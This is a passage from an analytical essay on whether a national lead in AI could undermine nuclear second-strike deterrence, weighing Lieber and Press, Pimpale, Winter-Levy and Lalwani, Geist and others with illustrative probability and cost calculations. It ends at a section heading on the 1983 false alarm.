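James Wirtz, another contributor to the 2007 letters, argued that the model's assumptions produced its conclusion. The model took Russian forces at their lowest readiness and American forces at their highest, used 2,890 warheads against 799 targets, and assumed that Russia would not fire before the first wave arrived. Wirtz added that a government is unlikely to gamble on such an attack in quiet times, when it has no pressing reason to. It might have one in a crisis, but by then Russia would have sent its submarines to sea and its launchers into the countryside. Lieber and Press answered that none of the letters questioned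 their finding that a disarming strike was possible, which was hardly fair to Wirtz, since he had questioned the assumptions behind it.

The retaliation thresholds worked out earlier help to weigh Wirtz's point about timing. A chance of retaliation above about 5 per cent would deter a calm government, while a frightened one would be deterred only above about 24 per cent. Suppose the "good chance" of complete success in 2006 was 80 per cent. The remaining 20 per cent chance of retaliation would deter the calm government but not the frightened one. Wirtz replies that a frightened government would not face odds that low, because a crisis bad enough to frighten it would also lead Russia to raise the chance of retaliation. His argument is persuasive for a state that disperses its forces promptly, but less so for one that hesitates for fear of looking aggressive.

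Much of the anger concerned motives. Blair and Chen (2006) objected particularly to the suggestion that Washington had sought a disarming capability on purpose. Lieber and Press had argued that the programmes looked like a deliberate plan because they were thrifty improvements to existing weapons, whereas ambitious officials seeking money would have asked for new submarines and bombers. By 2016 they had revised their view and held that the United States sought "strategic primacy", the ability to defeat enemy nuclear forces by every available means, including missile defence, cyberattack and conventional strikes as well as nuclear weapons.

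### What Russia and China did next

In the 2007 letters, Sauer predicted that neither Russia nor China would take significant countermeasures, since neither feared an American attack and one invulnerable warhead was enough to deter. Lieber and Press predicted that both countries would come under pressure to enlarge their arsenals and keep them at higher readiness.

Lieber and Press were right about this. Safranchuk (2006), in *Beyond MAD*, describes how Russian commentators dismissed their article as illogical and irresponsible, then speculated about why anyone had published it. President Vladimir Putin promised more money for defence. In the following years Russia introduced new mobile missiles and submarines, closed the gaps in its radar network and launched new warning satellites. Its land-based missile force never fell to 150 and is now about twice that size. In 2018 Putin presented several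 unusual weapons, including a nuclear-powered torpedo with intercontinental range, and described them as an answer to American missile defences.

China's buildup came later and was much larger. China had 18 intercontinental missiles in 2006 and now has more launchers for them than either Russia or the United States. In *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity*, Lieber and Press (2023) expected China to double its deliverable warheads from about 350 to 700 within a few years, and cited a Pentagon projection of at least 1,500 by 2035. China's large silo fields appeared about 15 years after the primacy articles, so American capabilities are unlikely to be the whole explanation. By then China was also much richer, and its relations with the United States were much worse.

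The critics of the nuclear revolution see all this as confirmation, because two governments that came to doubt their ability to retaliate responded as states always have, by arming. Jervis's side can reply that primacy, if it existed, lasted only a few years and brought the United States nothing visible, and that its rivals escaped it by familiar methods that both could afford. Fetter and Glaser had already warned in *Counterforce Revisited* (2005) against relying on nuclear counterforce to support a more assertive foreign policy, though they accepted that it might limit damage from a small arsenal.

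Each side is partly right about the episode. As Lieber and Press said, a state's nuclear forces could lose their survivability, but states could also restore it, at least if they were as large as Russia and China. Lieber and Press themselves wrote in 2016 that many countries could greatly improve the survival of their forces given enough time and motivation.

### The version that AI would have to overturn

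In the ambitious version of the nuclear revolution, second-strike forces are easy to keep, and rivalry fades as a result. Submarine tracking and the Chinese build-up were already strong evidence against this version before AI entered the debate. Better sensors would add to that evidence.

A narrower version of the theory, close to what Brodie wrote in 1946, has survived. It holds that a great power that keeps working at it can prevent any rival from being confident of escaping retaliation, and no government has yet tried to disarm or conquer a state in that position. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* describes an optimistic school with an even less demanding view, in which a vulnerable arsenal still deters because a small chance of nuclear retaliation is frightening enough. To overturn the narrower version, an attacker would need to achieve much more than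 the American navy did in the 1970s. It would have to threaten silos, mobile launchers and submarines at the same time, or the command system that serves them all, and be confident of success after the victim had put its forces on alert.

It would also need to reach that point before the victim could respond. The Soviet Union took more than ten years to protect its submarines, and it had that time because it also had missiles in silos. According to an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point, even superintelligent AI will probably only speed up the old contest between hiding and finding. Leads would be short and hard to measure, partly because AI would also help the hiders deceive. The opposite view is that AI could give one side a lead in so many technologies at once that the other would have no secure force to protect it while it caught up.

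## The view that a large lead in AI could end mutual vulnerability

The most detailed case that AI could end mutual vulnerability depends more on cheaper engineering than on any single new weapon. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a disarming strike has always been too expensive, and that AI could make it affordable for one country while its rival still paid the old prices. Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, expects this change by the mid-2030s, from AI that could do most office work and programming and much hardware design. His argument does not depend on superintelligence or better robots.

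In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale considers only the United States and China as possible attackers, because only they have both leading AI companies and large defence budgets. Russia appears as a target.

### Six things at once

Wohlstetter's six hurdles of 1958 stood in the way of the side that wanted to retaliate. Pimpale lists six requirements for the side that strikes first, which must meet all of them in the same attack:

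1. Prevent the victim from launching on warning, with weapons that arrive very quickly or by disabling the warning system.
2. Find every ballistic-missile submarine and destroy it within minutes.
3. Find and destroy every mobile launcher.
4. Destroy every silo.
5. Intercept the missiles that survive.
6. Overcome the nuclear taboo, the deep reluctance of leaders to use nuclear weapons at all.

Interceptors would make the other tasks easier, because an attacker that could stop the last few warheads could still succeed if it missed a submarine. The interceptors would still have to be extremely good. If 60 warheads survived and the interceptors stopped 95 per cent of them, three would get through. Even if they had a 99 per cent chance of stopping each one, the attacker would have only about a 55 per cent chance of escaping unharmed (0.99^60 ≈ 0.55).

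Pimpale expects cheap engineering to help an attacker most with finding submarines, intercepting missiles that survive the first strike, and overcoming the taboo against using nuclear weapons. Satellites and underwater drones would search for the submarines, and the satellites could also look for mobile launchers. Tens of thousands of interceptors would wait in orbit for the surviving missiles. On the taboo, he builds on Lieber and Press's work on small, accurate warheads and thinks a strike might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions. To strike before the other side could launch on warning, the attacker's submarines could fire missiles on low, fast paths that cover 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes.

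Pimpale's central premise is that these tasks have been too expensive but never physically impossible. That is fair for orbiting interceptors, which the United States studied in the 1980s and abandoned largely because of their cost. It is less convincing for submarines. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, point out that physics limits how much information, such as engine noise, can travel through churning seawater. The surface wakes that Pimpale wants radar satellites to detect show up only in certain conditions, and nobody has publicly shown that a navy could follow a whole submarine fleet this way at any price. The premise doesn't apply to the taboo, which doesn't depend on money, though a lower death toll would remove one of the reasons for it.

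An attacker would also find it very hard to have both surprise and a strong missile defence. In peacetime most nuclear weapons sit in known places, so an attacker who struck without warning would have to search only for the few submarines at sea. Pimpale considers this the most feasible version of the attack. But he also says that missile defence makes the whole scheme viable, and he admits that a country could hardly disguise so many interceptors during the three to five years it would take to build them. A rival that saw them being built would probably move its launchers out of their garrisons. Pimpale answers that the country with better AI could respond to each countermeasure faster than its rival could invent the next one.

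### Turning the cost-exchange ratio around

Suppose a country can build one more nuclear missile for 1 million dollars, and its opponent needs a 10 million dollar interceptor to stop it. The opponent must then spend ten dollars for every dollar spent on missiles, and Pimpale uses these figures to explain why nobody has built a defence against a large arsenal. If AI cut the interceptor's cost to 100,000 dollars while the missile still cost 1 million, the opponent could stop 500 new missiles, which cost 500 million dollars to build, for 50 million dollars instead of 5 billion.

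The reversal requires the interceptor's price to fall a hundredfold. Pimpale's general forecast for military hardware is a tenfold fall, which does much less.

| Fall in the interceptor's price | Price of one interceptor | Cost of cancelling $1 of missiles |
|---|---|---|
| None | $10 million | $10 |
| Threefold | $3.3 million | $3.30 |
| Tenfold | $1 million | $1 |
| Hundredfold | $100,000 | $0.10 |

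The table assumes that one interceptor is enough for each missile. If it took four, the defence would still pay four dollars for every dollar of missiles after the tenfold fall. Even at equal prices, though, the richer country could outlast the poorer one.

The example also gives the benefit of AI to one side only. If both countries' costs fell tenfold, the interceptor would cost 1 million dollars and the missile 100,000, and the ratio would still be ten to one. The effect therefore depends on the length of the lead. If AI halved the cost of weapons every year in both countries, but one country was behind the other, each year of delay would double the leader's advantage. The leader would have to be about 3.3 years ahead to bring a ten-to-one ratio down to even, and about 6.6 years ahead to reach the ratio in Pimpale's second case. He puts the current American lead over China at about seven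 months, which on this assumption would reduce the ratio only from ten to one to about 6.7 to one.

Pimpale expects the gap to widen because better AI would help develop still better AI, and governments would guard their laboratories' secrets more closely than companies do now. He is very uncertain which country would end up ahead. The argument is strongest for Russia, which he says would have to rely on freely available models several years behind the best ones. But Russia also has the largest stockpile for an attacker to destroy.

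### What the aerospace figures show

To support his forecast of lower costs, Pimpale examined the accounts of Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, two American companies that launch satellites. They spend 28 to 48 per cent of their money on research and development, mostly on engineers' pay and analysis. They spend another 21 to 22 per cent on administration, including finance, legal work and business development. The remaining 31 to 51 per cent goes on production, which includes engineering, manual work such as welding and assembly, and parts and materials from suppliers.

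Even if AI did all the research and administration for free, which is more than Pimpale claims, production would still cost 31 per cent of the original total at one company and 51 per cent at the other. Overall costs would therefore fall by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold fall, production would also have to become between two-thirds and four-fifths cheaper.

Pimpale thinks it could become much cheaper, because the price of parts includes a lot of intellectual labour. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost more than 100,000 dollars, although its camera sensor, housing and processor may cost only a few thousand. Most of the difference pays for design and testing, which the maker has to recover from a small number of sales. But an order for 50,000 star trackers would make the design cost per unit almost negligible even without AI, and the rival's suppliers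 could spread their costs in the same way. Testing costs are harder to reduce because somebody still has to shake, heat and freeze the device.

He also cites an index that the computer scientist Edward Felten and colleagues published in 2021, which scores industries by how much their workers' abilities overlap with what AI can do. Aerospace manufacturing scores 0.519, in the 70th percentile of all industries and close to real estate. The index measures exposure to AI, not how much money any company has saved by using it, so few people would take real estate's score as evidence that houses will soon cost a tenth as much.

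Pimpale estimates that AI could reduce the cost of an interceptor in the present American missile defence system from about 70 million dollars to about 3 million. But each interceptor also needs its own silo, which costs about 21 million, mostly for manual labour and materials that AI would do little to make cheaper. The combined cost would therefore fall from 91 million to 24 million dollars, less than fourfold. Pimpale suggests grouping interceptors so that several share the cost of a site. He also suspects that a company like SpaceX could build the interceptor for a quarter of its present price without AI, so part of the saving would come from better contracting.

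Time savings have a similar limit, known in computing as Amdahl's law. The part of a job that nobody can speed up limits how fast the whole job can go. If design takes 80 per cent of a weapons programme and experiments take the rest, a machine that designed everything instantly would make the programme only five times faster. Pimpale accepts this and considers mass production the largest technical uncertainty. It depends on skills that workers have never written down and, for weapons in orbit, on how many rockets are available to launch them. His figures make a two- or threefold saving believable if AI becomes as capable as he expects, but the larger savings remain a forecast.

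### Weapons nobody has planned for

Most of the weapons in Pimpale's scheme are old ideas made cheap, but Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, worry about ideas that nobody has had yet. They wrote the paper for Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. Planners there and elsewhere have to guess what science will make possible over a weapon's very long life. The US Navy began building the first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020, expects to receive it in 2031 and plans to use the class until late in the century. If AI suddenly speeds up research, an enemy might find a way to defeat the submarines long before the United States could replace them.

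AI has already produced sudden advances in some fields. In a regular contest to predict the shapes of proteins, accuracy on the most complex ones rose from about 14 per cent in 1994 to 32 per cent in 2016. Generous and colleagues calculate that, at that rate, researchers would have taken until the 2070s to reach the accuracy that AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, achieved in 2020. Another system identified nearly 400,000 new stable materials when researchers were finding about 2,500 a year.

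Generous and colleagues expect countries to use AI for "scientific strip-mining", their term for searching through huge numbers of possible solutions. Six mathematicians, each paid 20,000 dollars a month, might come up with one promising way to break a code in a year, at a cost of 1.44 million dollars. AI programs can generate and test a thousand candidate methods for a few hundred dollars. At 300 dollars per thousand, 1.44 million dollars would buy 4.8 million AI attempts, so AI would be the better value even if each attempt were a million times less likely to succeed than the mathematicians' idea.

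This reasoning applies only where answers are easy to check, as Generous and colleagues specify. A computer can check almost instantly whether a method has broken a code, but someone has to take a new sensor to sea to find out whether it can detect a quiet submarine. If each trial cost 10 million dollars, testing a thousand candidates would cost 10 billion. Generous and colleagues include new methods for identifying undersea vehicles among the problems suited to this kind of search. That may be right for programs that sort recordings a navy already has, but it is doubtful for a physical effect that nobody has measured. In addition, AlphaFold learned from a large public collection of known protein structures, and no comparable collection exists for enemy submarines.

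They know of no AI breakthrough so far that could undermine American military superiority, though they note that a government would keep such a breakthrough secret. This makes the argument hard to refute and its probability hard to estimate. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace thinks deterrence will probably survive AI, but he conceded in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that AI might invent methods nobody can now anticipate.

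Generous and colleagues doubt that any change to present weapons would reliably protect them against weaknesses AI finds. They recommend preparing many different ways to retaliate, including some that the United States developed but never deployed, so that no single discovery could defeat them all. They think that with constant innovation the United States could probably always respond in a way an aggressor would find unacceptable, although the effort might set off an arms race. If they are right, unforeseen weapons mainly threaten countries that cannot innovate as quickly.

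*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay posted on an online forum, argues that deterrence survived earlier inventions because they arrived slowly enough for rivals to adapt. It claims that if the United States had possessed a finished intercontinental missile in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers, it would have been strongly tempted to strike. On this view, a nuclear arsenal only gives a country time, which it must use to develop its own AI and new means of retaliation. The essay concludes that the United States probably could not disarm China, which has a strong AI industry. It predicts that Russia will fall behind until nuclear weapons are almost its only source of influence, and that the smaller nuclear powers would be even easier to overcome.

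### Disarming a rival and coercing it

The claim that AI could give one country dominance has a stronger and a weaker version. In the stronger version, the leading country could carry out a disarming strike and escape serious retaliation. In the weaker version, it could gain enough military and economic advantage to make a nuclear-armed rival give way, even though the rival's weapons still worked.

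Goldstein and Salib consider both, using the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) for highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. If AGI allowed one state to disable every other state's arsenal, that state could demand tribute or annex territory. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects superintelligent AI to find nuclear weapons with better sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. Goldstein and Salib are unsure whether AI could disable them. Nuclear weapons and missiles can work with 1950s technology, and because the weapons are not networked, an enemy cannot hack them directly, though it might attack the systems that transmit launch orders. A threatened government could also give more people authority to launch, or build a system that fires automatically, though either step would increase the risk of accidents.

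The forum essay also describes a first strike alone as unlikely to succeed. It describes a more plausible combination in which the leader destroys most of the other side's weapons, disrupts the command system for minutes or hours and shoots down the few missiles that remain.

Goldstein and Salib make the weaker claim that a country with AGI could win proxy wars even if every rival submarine stayed hidden, because nuclear threats are hard to believe when the stakes are limited. If the United States lost the AI race, it could probably still deter an invasion of its own territory but not Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. In the forum essay, the country leading in AI makes a series of demands, each too small to justify a nuclear war. It might build up overwhelming conventional forces around Taiwan, for example, while its propaganda persuaded Chinese leaders that they would lose a war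 there.

Pimpale connects the two claims by arguing that if the leader built its satellites and interceptors openly, the rival might decide that it could not survive a nuclear war, and so surrender without a fight. Short of surrendering, it might sign a treaty that conceded minerals, access to its markets or claims in space, because it expected worse terms later.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy answered such arguments by citing Jervis's point that disputes between nuclear states depend less on the balance of power than on the "balance of nerves". The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has limited influence over Russia on the issues that matter most to Moscow. Many small demands can also add up to a large risk. If each has a 2 per cent chance of provoking a nuclear response, the chance that at least one of twenty does so is about one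 in three (1 − 0.98^20). The forum essay accepts that nobody can predict which demand would provoke that response.

Its main precedent, the collapse of the Soviet Union after an exhausting arms race, supports only part of its case. The Soviet Union lost its allies and broke apart, but Russia kept its nuclear weapons, and three decades later fear of them helped keep American troops out of Ukraine. Even a nuclear monopoly has been less useful than the strong claim suggests. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, a summary of the interview, notes that the United States did not use its early monopoly to conquer the world. The monopoly also did not stop the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin for almost a year in 1948 and 1949. But the American stockpile was still very small, so the episode is a poor guide to what a country with thousands of nuclear weapons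 could extract from a rival with none.

The weaker claim is much easier to believe, but mutual vulnerability would not end even if it were true. If a state lost its influence abroad but could still destroy the leading state's cities, both would remain in the condition Brodie described.

### Why even a small chance worries them

Pimpale says a disarming strike may never become reliable, but he thinks the possibility matters because governments would act on it beforehand. A state that expected to lose its ability to retaliate might enlarge its arsenal, rely more on launch on warning or try to sabotage its rival's AI projects while that could still help. The loss might also be permanent, since the winner could stop the loser from rebuilding. On the earlier scale, which sets the harm of a nuclear war at 100, a 5 per cent chance of an equally bad loss is an expected harm of 5, so it would make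 sense to accept a harm of 1 from a measure that halved the chance.

As calculated earlier, a calm government would attack only if the chance of retaliation were below about 5 per cent, but a partial defence would raise that threshold. If interceptors reduced the expected loss from 100 to 30 and the possible gain stayed at 5, the attacker could accept a chance of about 14 per cent (5/35). Pimpale thinks that an authoritarian government, or one already at war, might be more willing than others to accept the loss of a city or two. Even with the partial defence, the attacker would have to be about 86 per cent sure of preventing retaliation, whereas its rival might start to arm if it saw a 5 per cent chance that the attacker could do so. A country could therefore spend years preparing for an attack that its rival would consider too risky.

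## The view that retaliation will survive AI

Pimpale's attacker would have to do six difficult things at once. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official who worked on technology competition with China, think demands like these will probably keep nuclear deterrence in place. *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence* (2025), a translated copy of their Foreign Affairs article, argues that AI will make the leading states richer and better armed but will not let them dictate to rivals that can still retaliate. They make the argument at greater length in the 80,000 Hours interview of March 2026.

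### Nearly perfect at every stage

An attacker could prevent retaliation in three ways. It could destroy the whole enemy arsenal before any of it was fired, which strategists call a splendid first strike. It could disable the nuclear command system, so that no launch order got through. Or it could build defences that stopped whatever the enemy launched. Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect AI to help with all three, for example by searching satellite images for mobile launchers, finding flaws in military networks and telling warheads from decoys. They doubt that it will help enough, because the defender needs only a small part of its arsenal to retaliate, so the attacker would have to succeed almost completely. In the interview, Winter-Levy said a single submarine can carry up to 200 warheads, which is close to the physical limit for an American one.

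An attacker that combined the three methods would not need any one of them to be perfect. Winter-Levy accepted that a cyberattack might delay the enemy's orders long enough for the attacker to find more of the enemy's submarines, and Pimpale counts on interceptors to stop any missiles the enemy still fires. The table shows what a combination might achieve against 300 warheads, each on its own missile. It uses the same success rate for destroying each warhead, cutting off the command system and intercepting each missile fired.

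| Success rate at each stage | Warheads left of 300 | Chance that at least one gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60 | 20% |
| 90% | 30 | 9.6% |
| 95% | 15 | 2.7% |

A calm government, using the earlier threshold of about 5 per cent, would hold back at 90 per cent but might attack at 95. The result depends heavily on the command system. Lalwani and Winter-Levy pointed out that destroying this system may not be enough, and cited Britain's sealed instructions and the Soviet Perimeter system. If the enemy's crews would fire without hearing from their capital, the chance in the last row that a warhead gets through rises from 2.7 to 54 per cent.

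Some strategists would say that a single warhead is too strict a test. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that most academics see little value in destroying 90 per cent of Russian or Chinese weapons, because the other 10 per cent would still devastate the United States. American governments have long disagreed, because they think losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. Winter-Levy considers this a political question that technology cannot settle. But even an official who cares about saving eighteen cities would need a very good reason to accept losing the other two, and it is hard to think of such a reason in peacetime.

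### Countermeasures and deception

Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect Russia and China to respond to better sensors, as nuclear states have responded to earlier inventions. Many responses are cheap and require no advanced AI. A state can hang nets over roads, build dummy launchers, drive the real ones faster and tell their crews to use the radio less. At sea it can jam sensors or play a recording of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. It can also use its own AI to plant false reports in the channels that enemy intelligence monitors.

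If a state with 100 mobile launchers adds 900 convincing dummies, an attacker that aims two warheads at every vehicle needs 2,000 warheads instead of 200. The United States has about 1,770 deployed. An AI system that recognised 95 per cent of the dummies would reduce the number needed to 290. But if it also mistook 5 per cent of the real launchers for dummies, five real launchers would survive.

In *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), RAND researcher Edward Geist doubts that more data can ever solve the attacker's problem. Herbert Lin of Stanford University reviewed his argument for the Arms Control Association in *More Data Is Not the Answer* (2025), and explains that it begins with unreliable information. A report of launchers near a village may come from a faulty sensor or an enemy agent. To decide which reports to ignore, an analyst needs a theory of which sources to trust, and the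 evidence for that theory may be false too.

Geist's other argument is about computing time. Each new report rules out some possible pictures of the battlefield, but a computer also has to reconcile it with all the others. If each report may be true or false, a computer that checked a trillion combinations a second would need 19 minutes to check every combination for 50 reports and about 40 billion years for 100.

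Real programs take short cuts, and Lin acknowledges that the mathematical results apply only to the hardest cases. A computer may do well on typical cases, and it can often find a nearly optimal answer much faster than the best one. That is good enough for most military purposes but much less useful for a disarming strike, where a plan guaranteed only to be half as good as the best could leave dozens of launchers intact. The enemy will also try to make the problem hard. Winter-Levy mentioned Geist's argument in the interview but was not sure he would go that far.

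Past forecasts give Geist some support. In 1996 General Ronald Fogleman, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, predicted that in the first quarter of the 21st century it would become possible to find, track and target anything that moved on the surface of the earth. That period has ended, and armies still hide vehicles from one another.

Geist expects AI to be especially useful for deception. He imagines "fog-of-war machines". Karadeniz (2025), in *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, describes these as systems that combine AI-generated fakes, false signals and tricks against radar. Lin adds that the defender can test such tricks against its own forces, for example by sending its aircraft to hunt its submarines, while the attacker has to guess what the enemy has prepared. This advantage is incomplete because the defender must also know how the enemy is searching. Soviet admirals knew their submarines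 well, yet for years they did not realise how easily the Americans could follow them. An attacker could also use the same machines to disguise its preparations.

A force can deter an enemy only if the enemy suspects it exists, so a state would benefit from letting the enemy know that it uses dummy vehicles and tunnels without revealing which vehicles are real.

### An attack nobody can rehearse

Lalwani asked 80,000 Hours to imagine an official telling the president that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would have to decide whether to believe it, and then launch hundreds or perhaps thousands of nuclear weapons based on that belief, knowing that the country could lose its cities if he was wrong. Brodie had the same doubt in 1978 about a Soviet attack on American silos.

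A high average success rate would not be enough to rule out retaliation. If AI has a 99 per cent chance of finding each mobile launcher, independently of the others, it has only a 37 per cent chance of finding all 100. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding them all, it would need about a 99.95 per cent chance of finding each one. Engineers might eventually achieve that in trials. But the president would also need to know whether the trials resembled the real attack, and could not learn this by repeating the same trials.

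Let u be the chance that the enemy has done something the trials left out, which would allow it to retaliate. Let e be the chance that the attack fails even if the trials were realistic. The chance of retaliation is then

r = u + (1 − u)e.

Better AI reduces e, but it can never reduce r below u. With u at 10 per cent, cutting e from 20 per cent to 1 per cent reduces r only from 28 per cent to about 11 per cent. A calm government would still hold back, but a frightened one with a threshold of about 24 per cent, which would have held back before the improvement, might now attack. The confidence problem is therefore a much better safeguard in ordinary times than in a severe crisis.

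The enemy can deliberately make u larger. Programs learn to recognise launchers from pictures, and Winter-Levy noted that many of the available pictures come from parades in Beijing, where the Chinese government chooses what to show. Winter-Levy and Lalwani also expect rivals to manipulate their missile tests so that American algorithms learn the wrong lessons about decoys. For some tasks, real data hardly exist. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, points out that engineers would have to train an early-warning system on simulated attacks because there is no large dataset of real nuclear attacks. Planners of a disarming strike would face the same shortage, since no nuclear power has ever had to protect its forces from one.

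Partial testing could supply some of the missing confidence, probably more than Winter-Levy and Lalwani allow. A navy can try to follow enemy submarines every day in peacetime and check its records when they return to port. If it located the whole fleet in each of 59 independent trials, it could conclude with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate was below 5 per cent. A state can also use satellites to follow launchers during the enemy's exercises, and measure missile accuracy on test ranges.

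Such tests cover the parts of an attack separately, against an enemy whose survival is not yet at stake and who may be holding back some countermeasures for a real war. The command system is even harder to test. An attacker cannot test its malware on the actual network, because the enemy might mistake this for the start of a nuclear strike. It would have to practise on a replica built from incomplete knowledge of a secret system.

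Simulation has a similar weakness. A million simulated attacks can expose mistakes in a plan, but if the programmers have misunderstood how Chinese crews would disperse, every simulation will contain the same error. Engineers can now prove mathematically that some kinds of AI program will never fail under standard conditions. A collection from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, which The Republic of Agora (2025) reproduces, argues that nuclear command systems need such guarantees because good average performance is not enough. A proof could rule out certain errors in the attacker's software, but not an enemy action that nobody had thought to include in the conditions.

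These reasons might make a careful leader hesitate, but a less careful one could ignore them. Horowitz describes a common pattern in which people at first expect too much of a new technology and later trust it too little. In the early period, a president might attack because he trusted a system that had missed a dozen launchers. Winter-Levy and Lalwani would then be right that the enemy could still retaliate, but deterrence would have failed.

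### The balance of nerves

Winter-Levy and Lalwani do not expect a state that can still retaliate to give way to a rival with far better AI on matters such as its territory or the survival of its government. They follow Schelling and Jervis in treating a dispute between nuclear states as a contest in willingness to take risks, and a state defending something vital will usually take more of them.

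In a hypothetical crisis, the leader in AI demands a change of government in a rival state. It values this at 10, the rival's rulers value their own survival at 80, and each side would lose 100 in a nuclear war. The rulers would accept up to an 80 per cent risk of war before giving way, and the AI leader only 10 per cent. If AI-designed defences halved the leader's losses, its limit would rise to 20 per cent, still far below the rulers' limit. The defences would have to prevent seven-eighths of the leader's losses to make the two limits equal. But in a dispute over fishing grounds that the leader valued at 10 and the rival at 15, halving the leader's losses would be enough to raise its limit above the rival's. On these assumptions, resolve protects a weaker state's most important interests but not its lesser ones.

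Preble and Ruiz (2026) reach a similar conclusion from history in *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn’t Matter*, a Stimson Center report. They argue that a modest force can deter a nuclear attack, but even a superior one is a poor way to make a rival change course. They examine the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Sino-Soviet border conflict of 1969, the Arab-Israeli war of 1973 and the Kargil war of 1999. In their account, the leaders regarded superiority as irrelevant at best and a source of dangerous pressure at worst.

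Preble and Ruiz also cite a 2017 book in which Sechser and Fuhrmann found that states with a nuclear monopoly over their opponent succeeded in 16 per cent of their attempts at coercion, compared with 33 per cent for states without nuclear weapons. Nuclear states may make harder demands, so the gap does not prove that nuclear weapons weaken a threat. Some officials have believed that relative losses matter. Kroenig quotes Harold Brown, then Secretary of the Air Force, who told Congress in 1968 that even 25 per cent casualties might not be enough for deterrence if American casualties were disproportionately higher.

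Preble and Ruiz confine their argument to attacks on a state's own territory. They leave out promises to protect allies, which they acknowledge are much harder to believe. A state that leads in AI would therefore have more room to press its demands in places like the South China Sea, as Goldstein and Salib feared.

Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web of June 2025 is awkward for the argument from resolve. *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence*, in Foreign Affairs, recounts how Ukraine used cheap drones to destroy Russian strategic bombers, although Moscow had long insisted that a conventional attack on its strategic forces could provoke a nuclear response. Resolve can explain in hindsight why Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, since Ukraine was fighting for its survival and Russia was not. But many people would have guessed beforehand that Russia's nuclear bombers were among its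 vital interests. A government with a large lead in AI might conclude, perhaps wrongly, that its rivals' other warnings were bluffs too.

AI might also make the weaker side's threats easier to believe. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) discusses a British survey experiment in which automated nuclear threats seemed more credible. But a survey is weak evidence of how a president would react in a crisis. A state making aggressive demands could also automate its threats just as easily.

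### Fast progress and small arsenals

Winter-Levy and Lalwani limit their claim to cases where a threatened state has time to respond, and they accept that very fast AI progress could leave that state's forces exposed for a while. Even then, they expect the attacker's military to change more slowly than its technology, because the military would have to test the new systems and rewrite its plans.

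They also have large nuclear powers in mind. Russia and China have far more territory than North Korea in which to hide launchers. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the missile defences now under discussion in Washington might be able to block North Korea's intercontinental missiles, but not an arsenal the size of Russia's.

Yet North Korea is also one of their main examples of resolve. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times its economic strength, by Winter-Levy's estimate, and still cannot force it to concede on the issues it cares about most. Its nuclear weapons are only part of the reason, because North Korea could shell Seoul with conventional artillery long before it had a bomb.

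## The view that the forces survive but deterrence becomes more dangerous

AI could make nuclear war more likely even if Winter-Levy and Lalwani are right that nuclear states will keep their ability to retaliate. Deterrence depends on what leaders believe about a rival's intentions and on how much time they have to check those beliefs. Zatsepina worries most about inadvertent escalation, in which one government does something on purpose and another mistakes it for a step towards nuclear war. This can happen without a technical fault, because a program can work as designed and still misread a signal.

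### From fear to launch on warning

If AI seems to be making submarines and mobile launchers easier to find, every nuclear power has to plan for the possibility of losing its weapons. It may then keep its forces closer to hair-trigger alert and take ambiguous signs of an attack more seriously. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) describe this sequence in *Against racing to AGI* and add that the impression that AI can find these weapons might be enough to start it.

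A simple calculation shows why. A government that launches on warning may start a war over a false alarm, while one that waits may lose its missiles. Let a be the probability that the alarm is real, C the cost of launching if it is false, and V the benefit of firing before the enemy's warheads arrive. Launching makes sense only when

a > C/(C + V).

A government that trusts its submarines to retaliate gains little by firing its silo missiles early, so V might be 5. If C is 100, it should wait unless it is more than 95 per cent sure. If it believes the enemy can find its submarines, V might rise to 50, and it would need to be only 67 per cent sure to fire. V depends on what the government believes, so it can rise even if the submarines are safe.

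The probability that an alarm is real depends on how likely an attack seemed beforehand. The next table gives this probability for a warning system that detects 99 per cent of attacks.

| Chance of an attack that day, before the alarm | If false alarms occur one day in 1,000 | If false alarms occur one day in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (ordinary times) | 1% | 9% |
| 1 in 100 (severe crisis) | 91% | 99% |

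An alarm from the same equipment is almost certainly false in ordinary times but probably real in a crisis. If the chance that it is real were 91 per cent, a government that trusted its submarines to survive an attack would wait and one that doubted this would fire, even though one such alarm in eleven would be false.

Faster weapons leave leaders less time to check a warning and decide how to respond. Suppose a missile fired from a nearby submarine takes ten minutes to arrive. If the first warning takes four minutes, confirming it takes three, and sending the order and launching takes two, the leader has one minute to decide. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that shorter decision times may lead to more errors of judgement and undermine ways of calming a crisis, such as hotlines between governments.

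The two sides may also disagree about what counts as a warning. Zatsepina points out that the Russian idea of "strategic deterrence", which entered official doctrine in 2010, covers military and non-military measures in peace and war. A Western program might therefore classify a Russian warning as preparation for an attack. Her argument is about concepts, and she makes no claim about which AI tools Russia has installed.

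### The false alarm of 1983

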